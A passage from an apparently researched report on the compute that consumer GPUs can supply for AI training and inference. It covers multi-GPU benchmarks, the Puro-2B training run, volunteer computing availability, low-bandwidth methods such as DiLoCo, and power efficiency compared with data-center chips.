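The effect on text generation is less clear. With tensor parallelism, two cards can generate text for one user faster than one card can, because each reads only half of the weights. The messages between them are small, so delay should matter more than bandwidth. Yet in *Dual RTX 5090 TP=2*, a thread on vLLM's forum, a user reported that peer-to-peer transfer raised the speed of two RTX 5090s by only about 2.7 percent in a single run. The user also mentioned others' reports of gains of 10 to 30 percent, but those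 tests changed several things at once.

The restriction on peer-to-peer transfers is stronger evidence of deliberate market division than the removal of NVLink. Users in the thread about the failing tests found that these transfers delivered correct data on the professional RTX 6000 Ada, which uses the same chip as the RTX 4090. Luo, Cui and colleagues conclude that the driver imposes the restriction, rather than the hardware, and their cards ran for more than two weeks without it.

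Nvidia gives no reason in its replies. One innocent explanation could be the cost of testing, since peer-to-peer transfer depends on the processor and motherboard as well as the card. Luo, Cui and colleagues warn that on cheaper processors, heavy direct traffic can be slower than sending the data through main memory. But a professional card in the same computer would face the same problem, and Nvidia supports peer-to-peer transfer on professional cards.

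### Four RTX 4090s with LLMQ

Good software can avoid much of this loss. Schultheis and Alistarh tested LLMQ on a workstation with four RTX 4090s and no peer-to-peer transfer, again using both mixed FP8/BF16 and BF16 alone.

| Parameters | Tokens per second (mixed) | Speedup over one card | MFU, mixed | MFU, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 181,000 | 3.9 | 55% | 71% |
| 1.5 billion | 71,000 | 3.6 | 60% | 75% |
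| 3 billion | 38,000 | 3.6 | 61% | 74% |
| 7 billion | 16,500 | 3.8 | 58% | 69% |
| 14 billion | 7,800 | 3.9 | 54% | 67% |
| 32 billion | 3,400 | did not run on one card | 51% | 65% |

Four cards were between 3.6 and 3.9 times as fast as one, so communication and other overheads reduced the combined speed by at most about a tenth. With the 14B model in BF16, MFU was higher on four cards (67 percent) than on one (59 percent). Each card held a smaller share of the model, which presumably left more memory for activations and larger batches.

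Most of this success comes from Schultheis and Alistarh's decision to have LLMQ copy data with the GPU's copy engines, separate units that only move data. Training programs normally communicate between GPUs through Nvidia's NCCL library, but on the RTX 4090s NCCL used the PCIe connection poorly and occupied processor cores that the GPU could have used for arithmetic.

Gradients from different cards must be added together, which copy engines cannot do. LLMQ therefore divides the work into three stages. Each card first adds its own gradients for its part of the layer to a running total, which frees the memory they occupied. The copy engines use this space to receive gradients from the other cards while the rest of the GPU works on the next layer. When the transfers and that layer's computation have both finished, the card adds the received gradients to its total.

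With the 14B model in the mixed format, this raised the speed by 81 percent, from 4,300 to 7,800 tokens per second. On four L40S cards, which allow peer-to-peer transfer, the gain was only 4 percent. NCCL therefore works well enough on professional hardware, and the gaming cards' low speed with it was partly a software problem.

LLMQ also benefits somewhat from the detour through main memory. Because the weights have to pass through it anyway, the program keeps a copy there. Each card can then read that copy in the backward pass and in later forward passes, so no other card has to resend the weights.

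An ordinary user might get speeds closer to those of LLaMA-Factory, which nearly matched LLMQ on one RTX 4090. On four, it trained the 14B model in BF16 at 2,600 tokens per second, half of LLMQ's 5,200. Adding three cards only slightly more than doubled LLaMA-Factory's speed.

### Eight RTX 4090s against eight A800s

Luo, Gao and colleagues compared a server with eight RTX 4090s to one with eight A800s. The A800 is a version of the A100 for the Chinese market, with NVLink running at 400 GB per second instead of 600. Their program, RoundPipe, uses pipeline parallelism, which needs little communication but leaves GPUs idle at the start and end of each step. At the start, the later GPUs wait for the first data to reach them, and at the end the GPUs run out of work one after another.

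To reduce this waiting, the software divides the batch into micro-batches and sends them through the pipeline in quick succession. In a simple pipeline with S equally slow stages and M micro-batches, the GPUs are idle for this share of the time:

(S − 1) / (M + S − 1)

Eight GPUs with one stage each and 16 micro-batches are idle 30 percent of the time. Dividing the model into more, smaller stages reduces this idle time, but in practice some stages take longer than others. The output layer, which scores every word in the vocabulary, takes much longer than the other layers, so the other GPUs have to wait for the one that holds it.

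RoundPipe avoids this by keeping the whole model in main memory and sending each stage to the next GPU in turn, rather than assigning layers to particular GPUs. The backward pass with recomputation takes about three times as long per layer as the forward pass, so a forward stage can contain three layers and a backward stage only one. The stages then take roughly equal time, and in the paper's simulations the idle share was below 4.5 percent. Data never passes directly between GPUs, so the block on peer-to-peer transfer makes no difference. Each GPU also fetches its next weights while still computing.

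On the RTX 4090s, RoundPipe was 1.48 to 2.16 times as fast as the best existing program for models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Its speed rose almost in proportion to the number of cards, from one to eight. For every model, it reached at least 76 percent of the speed of the best existing program on the A800s.

The RTX 4090s performed better relative to the A800s than their hardware ratings would predict. An RTX 4090 is rated at 165 TFLOP/s with FP32 accumulation and an A800 at 312, so the gaming cards had only 53 percent of the A800s' peak. They evidently used a larger share of their own peak than the A800s did, despite their slower links.

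The test conditions, however, favored the gaming cards. All programs recomputed activations, even though the A800s, with 80 GB of memory each, might not have needed to for the smaller models. In its fastest mode, RoundPipe also updates the weights one step late, so the GPUs never wait for the optimizer. Without this, it ran 1.15 to 1.63 times as fast as other programs on the RTX 4090s. On the A800s, RoundPipe ran up to 1.47 times as fast as the best existing program, so the gaming cards would compare less well if both servers ran the same software.

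The price difference is large enough to outweigh these objections. The server with RTX 4090s cost $2.32 an hour, and the one with A800s cost $8.16. The RTX 4090 server trained at 76 percent of the A800 server's speed, so it cost 37 percent as much per token.

However, this server had 800 GB of main memory, far more than a gaming computer has. RoundPipe needed at least 161 GB for Llama 3.1 8B and 653 GB for a 32B model.

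### Puro-2B on up to 96 RTX 5090s

In the largest of these demonstrations, Luo, Cui and colleagues trained Puro-2B from scratch on 1.4 trillion tokens, first on 24 RTX 5090s and then on 96.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090s | 24 | 96 |
| Tokens | 439 billion | 960 billion |
| Duration | 10.4 days | 7.2 days |
| TFLOP/s per GPU (median) | 238 | 192 |
| MFU | 73% | 59% |
| Cost by the team's accounting | $1,840 | $5,050 |

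The team reported the 73 percent, and the 59 percent is calculated the same way, by dividing the measured speed by 327 TFLOP/s, the card's peak for the run's mixture of FP8 and BF16. The first phase compares well with the 20 to 70 percent that Epoch AI found for training runs in general, most of them on data-center hardware.

The finished Puro-2B is a respectable small model but not a leading one. It averaged 57.8 percent on 15 tests of mathematics, programming, reasoning and knowledge. Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B, from 2024, scored 55.1 percent, and its successor Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 60.7 percent.

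#### How the cluster worked

Each server had eight cards, and the servers were connected by a network running at 400 gigabits per second, far faster than any home connection. The team avoided tensor parallelism because the links between cards were slow. In the first phase, they split the model into two pipeline stages and ran twelve copies in parallel. They placed the two stages of each copy on neighboring cards in the same server, so only the gradient exchange had to cross the network.

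The network was slower than PCIe in practice. When 24 cards in three servers added up their gradients, the team measured 8.9 GB per second with Nvidia's standard driver and 19.9 GB per second with their changes, which also let the cards exchange data directly with the network adapter.

They did not report how fast the training would have run with the standard driver, but a rough estimate is possible. A step covered 6.3 million tokens and took about 13 seconds on 24 cards. Each card exchanged the gradients and weights of about a billion parameters, or several gigabytes. Even at 8.9 GB per second, the exchange would take on the order of a second, and part of it could overlap with the arithmetic. The first phase would probably have run nearly as fast with the block in place.

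The second phase was more sensitive to communication. The team used four times as many cards with the same batch size, so each step took only four seconds, which left less time to hide the exchange of gradients. They give this as one reason the speed per card fell by 19 percent. The longer pipeline probably contributed too. It had four stages instead of two, and each copy of the model processed 32 micro-batches per step instead of 64. By the formula for a simple pipeline, these changes raise the share of time the cards sit idle from 1.5 to 8.6 percent, which would explain more than a third of the loss.

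Four times as many cards still gave 3.2 times the total speed. A larger batch would have kept the cards busier, but beyond a certain batch size, a model learns less per token.

#### The cost

The final training run took 22,514 GPU-hours, which the team prices at $6,891. This leaves out data preparation, earlier experiments, failed runs, evaluation and salaries, as well as processors, storage and networking, so the whole project must have cost considerably more.

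The $0.31 price per GPU-hour is also an estimate. Nvidia's license terms leave almost no public rental market for RTX 5090s, so the team spread the cost of its own hardware and electricity over five years. The H100 price used for comparison, $3.25 an hour, is a rental rate and so includes the owner's profit.

The conclusion that the gaming cards were cheaper does not depend on these details. The run needed about 1.7 × 10²² operations. H100s running at 70 percent of their BF16 peak, the rate the team assumes when estimating the cost of other models, would take 6,700 GPU-hours and cost about $21,900. The RTX 5090s would be cheaper unless they cost more than $0.97 an hour. That threshold would be lower if the H100s trained in FP8.

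#### Why a larger model would be harder

A model with two billion parameters suits this cluster unusually well. Its training state would exactly fill the memory of one RTX 5090, but splitting the model into two stages and dividing the optimizer state among its copies leaves enough room for activations. The cards can then do nearly all their work separately and exchange gradients every few seconds.

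Even so, memory was tight. The output layer needed about as much computation as several ordinary layers, so in the second phase the team split the 28 layers into groups of nine, nine, nine and one, and put the output layer with the group of one. They also had to change how the software distributed the optimizer state, because the standard method put too much of it on some cards. They write that a larger model would need a new design for memory and communication, perhaps with a smaller vocabulary or an output layer spread over several cards.

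The training state of a 70-billion-parameter model would fill the memory of 35 RTX 5090s (1.12 TB), not counting activations. A single copy would span at least five servers, so its pipeline would have to cross the network. By the simple formula, a 35-stage pipeline would need more than 300 micro-batches per copy to keep the idle share below 10 percent. Tensor parallelism would shorten the pipeline, but it needs the fast links that these cards lack.

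The arithmetic would also take much longer. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a 70B model needs 1.4 trillion tokens, as many as Puro-2B, and each token takes 35 times as much computation. Even if the 96 cards each sustained 192 TFLOP/s, training would take about a year.

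## Hours available and home internet connections

The cards that trained Puro-2B ran day and night in servers with a fast network between them. Most consumer hardware is in homes, where people switch it off, use it for other things and connect it through an ordinary internet line. A sum of peak speeds counts every device as if it ran AI software 24 hours a day.

People often call these devices idle, but the word can mean two things. A phone on a bedside table is idle because it is doing nothing. It can work for someone else only if its owner has agreed to this, installed the necessary software and left the phone on and connected. *Towards Decentralized and Sustainable Foundation Model Training with the Edge* counts idle time in the looser sense: people use their phones for three to six hours a day, so the phones do nothing for at least 75 percent of the time. The share of device-hours that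 outsiders can use is much smaller:

available share = share of devices enrolled × share of hours switched on and connected × share of those hours free for outside work

Suppose a gaming PC is on for five hours a day and its owner plays for two of them. The graphics card is idle for 22 hours but available for only three, or 12.5 percent of the day, because the PC is off for the other 19. If one owner in a thousand enrolls, 0.0125 percent of the total time of all such cards is available. The hours of play matter much less than how long the computer is on and how many owners enroll. On a computer that stays on all day, playing for four hours instead of two reduces the free time only from 22 hours to 20.

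### How many owners enroll

The longest record of enrollment comes from volunteer computing, in which people let scientists run calculations on their computers. Most of these projects use a program called BOINC. *BOINC* (Anderson, 2019), by the program's lead developer, reports about 700,000 active devices with 560,000 GPUs among them, which together delivered an average of 0.093 exaFLOP/s (one exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s). Anderson also calculated that more than 2 billion desktop and laptop computers with a peak of 3 TFLOP/s each would provide 6,000 exaFLOP/s. That is about 65,000 times as much as the volunteers' devices delivered.

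Enrollment explains most of this gap. The 700,000 devices were 0.035 percent of the 2 billion, a factor of about 2,900. The remaining factor of 23 is the ratio of the 3 TFLOP/s peak to the 0.13 TFLOP/s that the average enrolled device delivered. Old hardware is unlikely to explain this second factor, because Anderson describes the volunteers' computers as mostly modern and high-end.

Anderson nevertheless put the near-term potential at hundreds of exaFLOP/s, assuming that 5 to 10 percent of people who learn about volunteer computing take part and that their desktop computers are available about 60 percent of the time. Applied to 6,000 exaFLOP/s, these shares give 180 to 360 exaFLOP/s, but only if practically every computer owner learns about volunteer computing. In 2018, 14 years after the first BOINC project started, volunteers were still delivering 2,000 to 4,000 times less than that.

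An earlier forecast was also too optimistic. In *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing*, Anderson and Fedak estimated that about a million of the world's billion PCs, or 0.1 percent, took part in volunteer computing in 2006, and thought the share could rise by a factor of 10 or 100. By Anderson's later count, the share had fallen by about two-thirds. Very few phones took part. *Personal Volunteer Computing* (2018) calculates that the smartphones sold in 2015 and 2016 alone outnumbered the active volunteer computers by more than 3,000 to one.

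Payment might attract more owners than goodwill does. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses Bitcoin as a precedent and values its network's hardware and facilities at about $30 billion. But most of that is equipment people bought specifically for mining, so it is weak evidence of how many owners of gaming cards would rent them out.

### How many hours an enrolled device provides

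Once people enroll, their computers can be available for much of the day. Anderson and Fedak analyzed 331,785 computers that were working in February 2006 for SETI@home, a project that searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life. They multiplied five averages to find how much of the hardware's speed the project could use.

| Factor | Average |
|---|---|
| Share of time that the computer was on and running BOINC | 0.81 |
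| Share of that time in which the owner's settings let BOINC compute | 0.84 |
| Share of processor time that other programs left free | 0.90 |
| Share that went to SETI@home rather than to other BOINC projects | 0.92 |
| Effect of running every job on two computers | 0.50 |
| Product | 0.28 |

The first three factors give 0.61, which agrees with Anderson's later figure of 60 percent for desktop computers. They leave out the internet connection, which was present for 83 percent of the time BOINC was running. SETI@home's computers could keep working offline because they stored several jobs in advance, but work that needs a constant connection would have had about 51 percent of the hours.

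These figures are probably too high for today's homes. Being on 81 percent of the time means more than 19 hours a day, which is unusual for a laptop. The volunteers were also not typical owners. About a fifth of the computers were at work or school, and two users accounted for 4,770 computers. By default, BOINC stopped when someone used the mouse or keyboard, but 72 percent of users had set it to keep running.

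SETI@home ran slower than the product suggests. Its hardware could do 535 TFLOP/s on a standard test, so by that product the project should have had about 150 TFLOP/s. Anderson and Fedak give the actual rate as about 60 TFLOP/s in one place and 95.5 in another, or 11 to 18 percent of the hardware's total.

Phones face stricter conditions because computing for others drains the battery and mobile data can cost money. BOINC computes on a phone only when it is plugged in and fully charged, and communicates only over Wi-Fi. Federated learning, in which phones train a shared model on data that never leaves them, similarly usually requires the phone to be unused, charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi. If a phone spends eight hours a night on its charger and needs two hours to fill its battery, BOINC can use it for six hours, or 25 percent of the day. Anderson's figure for mobile devices is 40 percent.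 Both figures are well below the 75 percent of the time that phones are idle, and both apply only to phones whose owners have enrolled.

### Folding@home in 2020 and since

Enrollment can rise quickly when people have a strong reason to help. In early 2020, researchers at Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move, began to study the virus that causes COVID-19. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021) reports that the project grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million in less than three months. On April 13 the project announced a speed of about 2.4 exaFLOP/s (2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s), according to Windows Central's *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer*. Epoch AI gives the peak as 2.43 exaFLOP/s, more than the world's 500 fastest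 supercomputers combined.

That number overstates how much computing the devices were doing at any one moment. The project's website counted every processor that had returned work in the previous 50 days, whether or not it was still running. One user in the forum thread *Over 2 exaflops!* had a single computer that showed up as 13 active clients. The figure is also in "x86-equivalent" operations, which means the project converts the GPUs' work into the number of operations an ordinary CPU would need for it, and this roughly doubles the total. In March 2020 the website showed 0.474 exaFLOP/s without the conversion and 0.958 with it, according to figures a user copied into the thread *F@H OS Stats*. At the same ratio, the peak of 2.43 exaFLOP/s would be about 1.2 without the conversion.

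Zimmerman and colleagues made a more careful estimate by counting only devices that took part within a three-day window, about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million CPU cores. They calculated a peak of 1.01 exaFLOP/s, again in x86-equivalent operations. AnandTech had reported nearly 430,000 GPUs in March from the 50-day count, so the longer window probably included many cards that had stopped or that the website had counted more than once. But the three-day estimate assumes only 1.67 TFLOP/s per GPU before conversion, a third of what the GTX 980, a 2014 gaming card, can reach.

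Nobody measured the total directly, and the project could not keep all of these devices busy. A user in *Over 2 exaflops!* estimated that the project's servers were handing out about 130,000 jobs an hour and would need to hand out more than 400,000 to keep every device busy.

Folding@home's total of 2.43 exaFLOP/s is also a poor guide to the compute available for AI. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, calculate that GPUs provided about 94 percent of it, but warn against applying the figure to AI because the workloads are so different. Dividing the total by the H100's BF16 peak gives about 2,500 H100s, but Folding@home's figures refer to the speed of a card's general-purpose cores, and dividing by the H100's FP32 peak on those cores gives 36,000. Protein simulations also split into pieces that run for tens of minutes to a few days without contacting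 the server, which suits home connections far better than most AI training does.

By October 31, 2025, Folding@home had fallen to 0.025 exaFLOP/s in x86-equivalent operations (0.013 without the conversion), about 1 percent of its peak. This was less than before the pandemic, when a user in the same thread put the total at about 0.09, even though graphics cards had since become several times faster. At its peak, the project had enrolled perhaps 0.05 percent of the world's PCs.

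### Interruptions and mixed hardware

A volunteer's computer can become unavailable at any moment. Javadi (2009), in *Statistical Models of Availability*, recorded when 226,208 SETI@home computers were available between April 2007 and January 2009. The records contain 102 million separate periods of availability and 57,800 years of CPU time, so the average period lasted about five hours. Owners also lose interest, and in the 2006 data the average computer stayed with the project for 91 days.

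BOINC handles short interruptions well because its programs save their progress every few minutes and resume from there. If a computer never returns a job, the server reassigns it only after the deadline passes, which may be weeks later. This delay hardly matters in a search through millions of separate recordings, but in training, each update of the weights builds on the one before, so a missing result can hold up all the other computers.

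The risk of losing at least one card grows quickly with the number of cards. Suppose each card is available for five hours on average, drops out at random and has to exchange results every 45 minutes. It has an 86 percent chance of lasting until the next exchange. The chance that 20 such cards all last until then is only 5 percent, so the software must be able to continue when some drop out.

Chips also fail in data centers, though the problem is milder there. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that divides chips into groups that train separately, so a failure stops only one group, which rejoins the run when it returns. In simulations with frequent failures, the chips spent 88 percent of their time on useful training, compared with 27 percent for ordinary data parallelism. Home devices would need this kind of design even more, but the simulations did not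 include them.

Differences in speed between devices also waste time. Anderson notes that a job that takes five minutes on a desktop with a fast GPU could take a week on a phone. If an RTX 5090 and a laptop RTX 4060 received equal shares of every training batch, the faster card would wait 86 percent of the time. Software can avoid this by giving slower devices less work, as BOINC does by sending them smaller jobs. Douillard's system also lets groups run at their own pace, and it trained a model on two generations of Google's chips without losing accuracy. But those chips were all in data centers and differed much less than a phone and a gaming PC do.

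Developers also have to write and test programs for many kinds of hardware. SETI@home needed 86 versions of two programs. Even so, projects cannot use every device. In 2020, Folding@home's forum moderators explained in *F@H OS Stats* that the project could not use the GPUs in Apple's computers.

### Checking results from untrusted machines

Volunteers are anonymous, and their computers sometimes return wrong results because of faulty hardware. In a 2010 test on Folding@home, two-thirds of the GPUs examined had memory errors. Some volunteers also cheat because they compete for the credit that projects award for completed work.

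The simplest safeguard is to send each job to two unrelated computers and compare their answers, with a third computer to settle disagreements. This at least halves the available compute, which is the 0.50 in the SETI@home table. BOINC later introduced a method that needs less duplicate work. It keeps a record of each computer's results for each program, and after a run of correct results it repeats that computer's jobs less and less often. According to Anderson, this recovers nearly all of the lost capacity while keeping the error rate low.

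Different processors round numbers differently, so two correct results may not be identical, which can make them difficult to compare. Many projects accept small discrepancies. For simulations in which these grow large, BOINC sends the second copy of a task only to a computer of the same type. Rounding differences also build up over thousands of training steps, so verifying a volunteer's work exactly may require the same model of card.

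A trusted GPU can check a language model's answer much faster than it could write one, because it can read the finished text in one pass and test whether the model was likely to have written it. With Qwen3-4B, an RTX 5090 read text about 150 times as fast as it wrote an answer for one user. The test still has to allow for rounding differences.

### Exchanging gradients over a home connection

Devices that train a model together also lose time to their internet connections. The loss works like a further discount on their compute:

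share of time spent computing = computing time ÷ (computing time + exchange time)

Epoch AI puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits per second (Mbps). An RTX 5090's PCIe connection can send data more than 8,000 times as fast.

In ordinary data parallelism, the devices exchange gradients after every batch. Epoch AI assumes 32 bits per gradient and counts each one twice, once for sending it and once for receiving the combined result. At 60 Mbps, the devices can finish an exchange within ten minutes only if the model has at most about 600 million parameters. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, each exchange would take eight days. Training DeepSeek-V3 involved about 235,000 updates, so the exchanges alone would take 5,000 years.

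DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, makes exchanges much less frequent. Each node, which may be one computer or a whole data center, starts with the same copy of the model and trains it alone on its own data for many steps. The nodes then average the changes in their weights since the last exchange. A second optimizer applies the average to the shared model, and every node continues from the new version. Epoch AI reports that nodes can take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the traffic 500-fold.

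Nodes can also send less data each time. Rounding the changes from 32 bits to 8 or 4 bits makes them four or eight times smaller. Sending only the largest changes also reduces the data. In both cases, the software can store what it left out and add it to a later exchange so that it isn't lost.

The table applies these methods to a hypothetical group of RTX 5090s in separate homes. Each card trains a two-billion-parameter model at 200 TFLOP/s, close to the speed of the cards that trained Puro-2B. Each card processes 500,000 tokens per step, which takes 30 seconds.

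| Steps between exchanges | Bits per number sent | Computing time | Exchange time at 60 Mbps | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 0.5 min | 36 min | 1% |
| 100 | 32 | 50 min | 36 min | 58% |
| 100 | 8 | 50 min | 9 min | 85% |
| 500 | 8 | 250 min | 9 min | 97% |

A slow connection therefore need not leave a card idle much of the time, at least with a model this small. A larger model takes longer to exchange, and DiLoCo also requires every node to have enough memory to train a full copy of the model.

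The larger loss occurs because the copies drift apart while they train separately, so the model learns less from the same number of operations. According to Epoch AI, going from one node to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. Eight nodes then achieve about as much as 5.3 would without this loss. If the cards in the third row of the table formed a group of eight, the two reductions together would leave 57 percent of their compute.

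The loss probably grows with the number of nodes. Epoch AI extrapolates to 10,000 nodes and gets a factor of six, so they would do as much work as about 1,700 nodes with no loss. The extrapolation goes far beyond eight nodes, so the true factor could be quite different.

### INTELLECT-1 and other training runs

Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens. The training nodes were on different continents. They took 100 steps between exchanges and sent 8 bits per number. According to Epoch AI, they computed for about 38 minutes and then synchronized for seven, so they spent 84 percent of the time computing.

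INTELLECT-1's nodes had more memory than ordinary home computers, since each copy of the model needed 160 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, as much as five RTX 5090s have together. Their connections must also have been faster. By Epoch AI's method, an exchange of this size takes 44 minutes at 60 Mbps, and finishing it in seven minutes requires about 380 Mbps. With typical home connections, the same nodes would have spent only 46 percent of their time computing.

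The finished model was fairly weak for its size. Epoch AI estimates that it was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model that Alibaba trained with a similar amount of compute around the same time. Epoch AI compares models by training compute and considers the loss modest. Kryś and colleagues compare them by size and find that models trained this way do worse than others, but note that the developers mainly wanted to show that the method works.

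A later version of DiLoCo reduces the waiting by exchanging one part of the model while the nodes continue to train. Douillard's system, which builds on this work, reduced the required bandwidth from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84 in a simulation with eight data centers. That is still 14 times the typical home upload speed. In a real test, the system trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

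The largest active network that Epoch AI found at the end of 2025 was Templar, which was training a model with 72 billion parameters at an effective 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. It uses a method related to DiLoCo that sends only part of the changes. Training a full copy of such a model takes more than a terabyte of memory, so Templar's compute is poor evidence of what gaming cards at home can provide.

Pipeline parallelism suits small devices better, because each one holds only a few layers, but it has to send data for every token. If four RTX 5090s in different homes split Llama 3 8B, a card in the middle of the pipeline uploads 8 KB of activations to the next card and 8 KB of gradients to the previous one for each token. At 60 Mbps it can do this for about 460 tokens per second, less than 3 percent of the more than 16,000 its arithmetic units could process.

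Another company, Pluralis Research, developed a way to cut this traffic by up to a hundredfold by restricting the activations to a small range of patterns that take fewer numbers to describe. With a hundredfold reduction, the connection in the example could carry about 46,000 tokens per second and would no longer be the bottleneck. Network delays between homes would still slow training, as would cards that drop out. Epoch AI reports that Pluralis has trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters on a network of volunteers. Of the runs described here, this one comes closest to training on pooled consumer devices.

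Slow connections also limit a pipeline less when the model is larger. Doubling the width of every layer doubles the activations that a card must send but quadruples its arithmetic, so the card computes for twice as long per byte sent. Each layer also needs more memory.

### Generating text for reinforcement learning

Developers often use reinforcement learning (RL) to improve a trained language model's reasoning. The model generates many answers to each problem, a program scores them, and a training step makes the better answers more likely. Only the training step needs gradients. The computers that generate the answers do not have to communicate with one another, and they send back only text and a little data for checking it.

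A device uploads far more data when it sends gradients for training than when it sends an answer from inference. At four bytes per token, an answer of 10,000 tokens takes up 40 KB, which a 60 Mbps connection can send in about five milliseconds. The 32-bit gradients of a model with 32 billion parameters take up 128 GB, which would take almost five hours to send over the same connection.

The computers do have to download new weights as training proceeds. For the same model, the weights are 64 GB at 16 bits, which takes 28 minutes to download at 300 Mbps. In asynchronous RL, the computers keep writing answers with an older version of the model during the download. Epoch AI says this version is often two to five training steps behind.

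Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 nodes generated answers to train QwQ-32B, an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Generating the answers took four times as much compute as the training itself, so about 80 percent of the work needed no exchange of gradients. The share was this high partly because the software discarded any group of answers to the same problem if all were right or all were wrong, since such groups provide no information about how to improve the model.

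RL also produces larger batches than one person chatting at home can, so a card can use much more of its arithmetic speed. The model must still fit in the card's memory, and at 16 bits QwQ-32B is twice the size of an RTX 5090's.

It is less clear how much INTELLECT-2 gained from the training. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which it seemed to do worse than the model it started from. They could not tell whether the cause was the decentralized method or how developers use RL more generally.

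## Power and heat

A graphics card running around the clock turns all the electricity it uses into heat. How much AI work a consumer device can do therefore also depends on its speed per watt, its owner's electricity price, and how much heat its case and the room can carry away.

### Rated speed per watt

Dividing a chip's peak by its maximum rated power gives its TFLOP/s per watt, which equals trillions of operations per joule because a watt is one joule per second. The table uses dense peaks, and its FP8 figures are for FP32 accumulation. All the power ratings come from NVIDIA, with the B200's taken from the *HGX B200 PCF Summary*.

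| Chip | Rated power (W) | BF16, TFLOP/s per watt | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 350 | 0.20 | none | none |
| RTX 4090 | 450 | 0.37 | 0.73 | none |
| RTX 5090 | 575 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 2.9 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 600 | 0.84 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| RTX PRO 6000 Max-Q | 300 | 1.46 | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| H100 | 700 | 1.41 | 2.8 | none |
| B200 | 1,000 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9.0 |

The H100 delivers about four times as many peak BF16 FLOP/s per watt as the RTX 4090 or RTX 5090, and the B200 about six times as many. The RTX 5090 is no more efficient than the RTX 4090, because its BF16 peak is 27 percent higher but it uses 28 percent more power.

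Switching to FP8 doesn't change the H100's efficiency lead over the RTX 5090 if both chips accumulate in FP32. If a program can accumulate in FP16, the RTX 5090's efficiency doubles to 1.46 TFLOP/s per watt, and the H100's lead falls to a factor of two. In FP4, the RTX 5090 matches the H100's FP8 efficiency, but the B200 is still three times as efficient.

### Why gaming cards do less per watt

The professional cards built on the RTX 5090's chip design have the same type of memory and the same bandwidth, so comparing them with the RTX 5090 makes it possible to separate the causes. According to NVIDIA, the 300 W version of the RTX PRO 6000, called Max-Q, has a BF16 peak of 438.9 TFLOP/s. Per watt, that is four times the RTX 5090's peak and slightly more than the H100's.

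The limit on FP32 accumulation accounts for a factor of 2 of this difference. Another factor of 1.15 comes from the 600 W professional card, which has more working cores and a faster clock for only 4 percent more power. The remaining factor of 1.74 comes from the power setting, because the Max-Q card has half the power of the 600 W card but a boost clock only 13 percent lower.

Lower clocks save power because a chip also needs less voltage to run at them. The power that goes into switching its circuits is roughly proportional to

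voltage² × clock rate

If the voltage falls in proportion to the clock rate, power falls with the cube of the clock rate. Gaming cards run at high clocks because buyers want the most frames per second from one card. A data center can instead buy more chips and run each one more slowly.

By the same formula, a clock 13 percent lower should cut power by about a third, but the Max-Q is rated at half the power of the 600 W card. The Max-Q therefore probably cannot hold its boost clock during heavy matrix multiplication. If so, its real advantage in FLOP/s per watt is smaller than the nominal factor of 1.74.

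Memory type affects the rated figures less than people often assume. The H100 and B200 use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips next to the processor, whose short connections use less energy per bit than those of a graphics card. Patel and Singh put the energy needed to read 64 bits from external memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), against a few picojoules for an operation, but these values describe an old manufacturing process. With those values, an RTX 5090 reading at full speed would use 290 to 580 W for memory alone, yet the Max-Q card reads just as fast while using no more than 300 W in total. Modern graphics memory must therefore use much less energy per bit, although moving data still takes far more energy than arithmetic.

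### Throttling in a data-center card

Chips also slow down, or throttle, in data centers. Schultheis and Alistarh ran one large matrix multiplication on several cards and compared the speed with the official peak. The RTX 4090 reached 103 percent of its rating, while the L40S, a data-center card with the same chip design, reached about 75 percent (270 of 362 TFLOP/s). Schultheis and Alistarh suspect that heat or a power limit held the L40S back, but they give no clock rates or temperatures that would confirm this or rule it out.

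Power plausibly limits the L40S, which can draw up to 350 W against the RTX 4090's 450 W and has no accumulation limit. The RTX 4090's accumulation limit probably makes it easier for the card to hold its clock speed, which would be one reason gaming cards show such high MFU. It also means that an RTX 4090 may draw less than 450 W in BF16 training.

At full rated power, the measured speeds come to 0.77 TFLOP/s per watt for the L40S and 0.38 for the RTX 4090. The L40S therefore delivers 2.0 times as much compute per watt, compared with 2.8 times according to the nominal specifications. The accumulation limit accounts for almost all of the measured difference.

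Throttling explains only part of the L40S's poor training results. Four L40S cards reached 42 percent MFU with a 14-billion-parameter model in BF16, compared with 67 percent for four RTX 4090s. The L40S's utilization rises to 56 percent when measured against the 270 TFLOP/s it can actually reach, but that is still lower than the RTX 4090's.

### Whole systems and cooling

Power ratings for chips alone overstate the efficiency of data centers, because servers also power CPUs, fans and network equipment. According to NVIDIA, a server with eight B200s draws up to 14.3 kW, or 1.79 kW per GPU. Using this figure lowers the B200's performance per watt from 2.25 TFLOP/s to 1.26 TFLOP/s.

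A gaming computer has less to power besides its card. If the other parts and the losses in the power supply add 150 W, an RTX 5090 system draws 725 W and has 0.29 TFLOP/s per watt. The B200's advantage in FLOP/s per watt then falls from a factor of 6.2 to 4.4.

Cooling adds perhaps 10 to 50 percent to a data center's power consumption. At 30 percent, the B200 system drops to 0.97 TFLOP/s per watt, 3.3 times the figure for a home computer without air conditioning. If the home also needs air conditioning, removing 725 W of heat takes roughly another 240 W, and the ratio returns to about 4.5.

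### A million cards

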